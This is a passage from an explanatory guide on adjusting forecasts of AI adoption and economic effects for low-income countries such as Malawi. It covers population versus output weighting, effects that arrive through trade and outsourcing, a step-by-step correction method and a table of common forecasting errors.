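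Assuming a fixed delay may also be too optimistic, since use of computers and the internet mostly levelled off at a lower point in poorer countries. If rich countries' growth rose by 10 percentage points and a poor country's by only 5, the income gap between them would widen by about 5 percent a year while the difference lasted. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), an IMF working paper, pays special attention to countries below a threshold of skills and recommends making AI cheaper to learn and put into practice there, instead of concentrating on access alone. If such a threshold exists, a country below it may not simply follow the leaders' path a few years later.

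### Counting output or counting people

A slow start in the poorest countries hardly changes a forecast of world output. Low-income countries have about 9 percent of the world's people but produce only about 0.5 percent of its output at market exchange rates. No country in the group has an income above $1,175 a person, while the world average is about $14,000, so even if all 25 countries were at that ceiling, they would produce less than 1 percent of world output.

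To correct a world figure, multiply the error in the low-income figure by the group's share:

change in world figure = group's share × (corrected figure for group − original figure for group)

The table uses invented forecasts that originally treated every country alike.

| Forecast for 2035 | Original figure | Corrected figure for low-income countries | Corrected world figure |
|---|---|---|---|
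| Gain in output from AI | 10% | 1% | 9.96% |
| Share of people who use AI | 50% | 10% | 46.4% |

The correction barely changes the output forecast but lowers the user forecast by more than 300 million people. The true reduction would be somewhat larger because the population of low-income countries is growing faster than the world's.

Low-income countries matter most in forecasts of when nearly everyone will use AI. If 98 percent of people everywhere else used it, about 65 percent of people in low-income countries would also have to use it for the world figure to reach 95 percent. That is more than the share of Malawian adults who own a mobile phone today. A health ministry or charity that plans to reach people through AI can't ignore these countries, although an investor can safely leave them out of a forecast of an AI company's revenue.

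### Effects that arrive without local adoption

A country can gain or lose from AI that nobody in it uses. If a bank in London uses an AI agent to answer customers' calls, it may cancel its contract with a call centre in Nairobi, even if few Kenyan firms use agents.

Some early evidence comes from a World Bank report of a study covering 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. The study compared online postings for jobs that AI can easily replace with other postings. After the release of ChatGPT, postings for the replaceable jobs fell clearly in high-income countries. The fall in the other countries was much smaller and could have been due to chance. This is only somewhat reassuring, since few employers in poor countries advertise online and most of the data probably come from middle-income ones.

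The effect is easier to see among firms that sell abroad. Data on about 196,000 firms in South Asia show that after ChatGPT's release, hiring slowed more at local branches of multinationals and at suppliers to foreign customers than at firms serving the home market. On average, postings for jobs highly exposed to AI fell by only 1.6 percent relative to postings for jobs with low exposure, but monthly listings fell by about 20 percent for the most exposed office jobs that AI could readily replace. Firms that sell abroad may also have adopted AI sooner themselves, so foreign customers may not explain the whole difference.

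Studies disagree about how AI affects outsourcing. The World Bank cites one that finds AI increased the work sent to developing countries, one that finds no measurable effect, and one that finds it reduced outsourcing on online platforms. All three could be right about different kinds of work. AI makes a bookkeeper in Nairobi more productive and therefore better value for foreign clients, but this advantage lasts only until AI can do the whole job.

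Knowledge-intensive services such as finance and computing matter more for growth than their share of jobs suggests. In Kenya, they provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Malawi has few of these jobs to lose, but it could lose the chance to raise incomes by adding them, as India and the Philippines did. A forecaster should therefore consider lowering the forecast for Malawi's long-run growth rather than for its employment next year.

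Trade can also bring benefits. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase global trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, partly by making customs and translation cheaper. An accounting firm in Nairobi that used AI agents might keep the wholesaler's books for less than an accountant in Lilongwe charges. The wholesaler would get much of the benefit of an agent without running one, but would still need foreign currency to pay the firm. Likewise, a malaria drug discovered with AI could save lives in a village where nobody uses AI. A forecast of the drug's effect should account for weak clinics and supply chains, but not for low AI adoption.

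Supplying the AI boom has mostly benefited countries that already use AI heavily. Eight of the 20 countries with the highest ChatGPT use are also among the 20 largest exporters of goods that AI needs, such as chips and electronics. In October 2026, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva warned that the benefits of AI were concentrating in a small group (Patel, 2026, *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns*). Meanwhile, higher memory chip prices have made phones less affordable in countries that sell almost nothing to the AI industry.

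### Correcting a forecast step by step

1. Decide whether the forecast is about capability, use or economic effects. Change a capability forecast only if the tests differ from the local task, for example in language.
2. Find the current ratio between the country and the place the forecast describes, measuring both in the same way.
3. Shrink that ratio at the pace at which countries caught up on earlier technologies.
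4. Adjust for the binding constraint, but only as far as it is worse than in most poor countries. The historical pace already reflects ordinary power cuts and weak courts.
5. For an economic forecast, also correct exposure and the saving per task, then add effects that arrive through trade.
6. To correct a world total, weight the result by output or by population, depending on what the forecast counts.

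Suppose a forecaster expects half of American firms to use AI agents by 2035 and wants a figure for Malawi. American firms are now about eight times as likely as Malawian firms to use them, based on the earlier rough estimate of 3 percent for Malawi. If the logarithm of that ratio shrinks by 4 percent a year, the ratio will be about 4.3 in 2035, which implies that 12 percent of Malawian firms will use agents. The forecaster might lower this to 8 percent because Malawi's dollar shortage is unusually severe. That adjustment is a judgement, and there is so little data that a range of 4 to 16 percent would be appropriate.

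Firms' expectations also suggest that forecast ranges should be wider for poorer countries. The World Bank asked firms how much AI would raise their output over three years with the same number of workers. Average answers across slow and fast scenarios ranged from 3 to 8 percent in the United States and from 2 to 21 percent in the six developing economies.

| Common error | Why it goes wrong | Correction |
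|---|---|---|
| Assuming that cheaper or better AI will spread equally fast everywhere | Checking, errors and upkeep don't become cheaper at the same rate | Forecast adoption separately |
| Using an average for developing countries | China, India and other middle-income countries dominate it | Use data for the country, or for low-income countries |
| Counting an obstacle twice | Historical gaps in adoption already include bad infrastructure | Adjust only for unusual conditions |
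| Treating a scenario as a forecast | The IMF's 4 percent requires several changes at once | Give each scenario a probability |
| Assuming that no adoption means no effect | Foreign customers, competitors and inventors use AI too | Forecast effects through trade separately |
| Applying one discount to all AI | An agent reached by phone needs far less than a robot | Make a separate forecast for each delivery mode |
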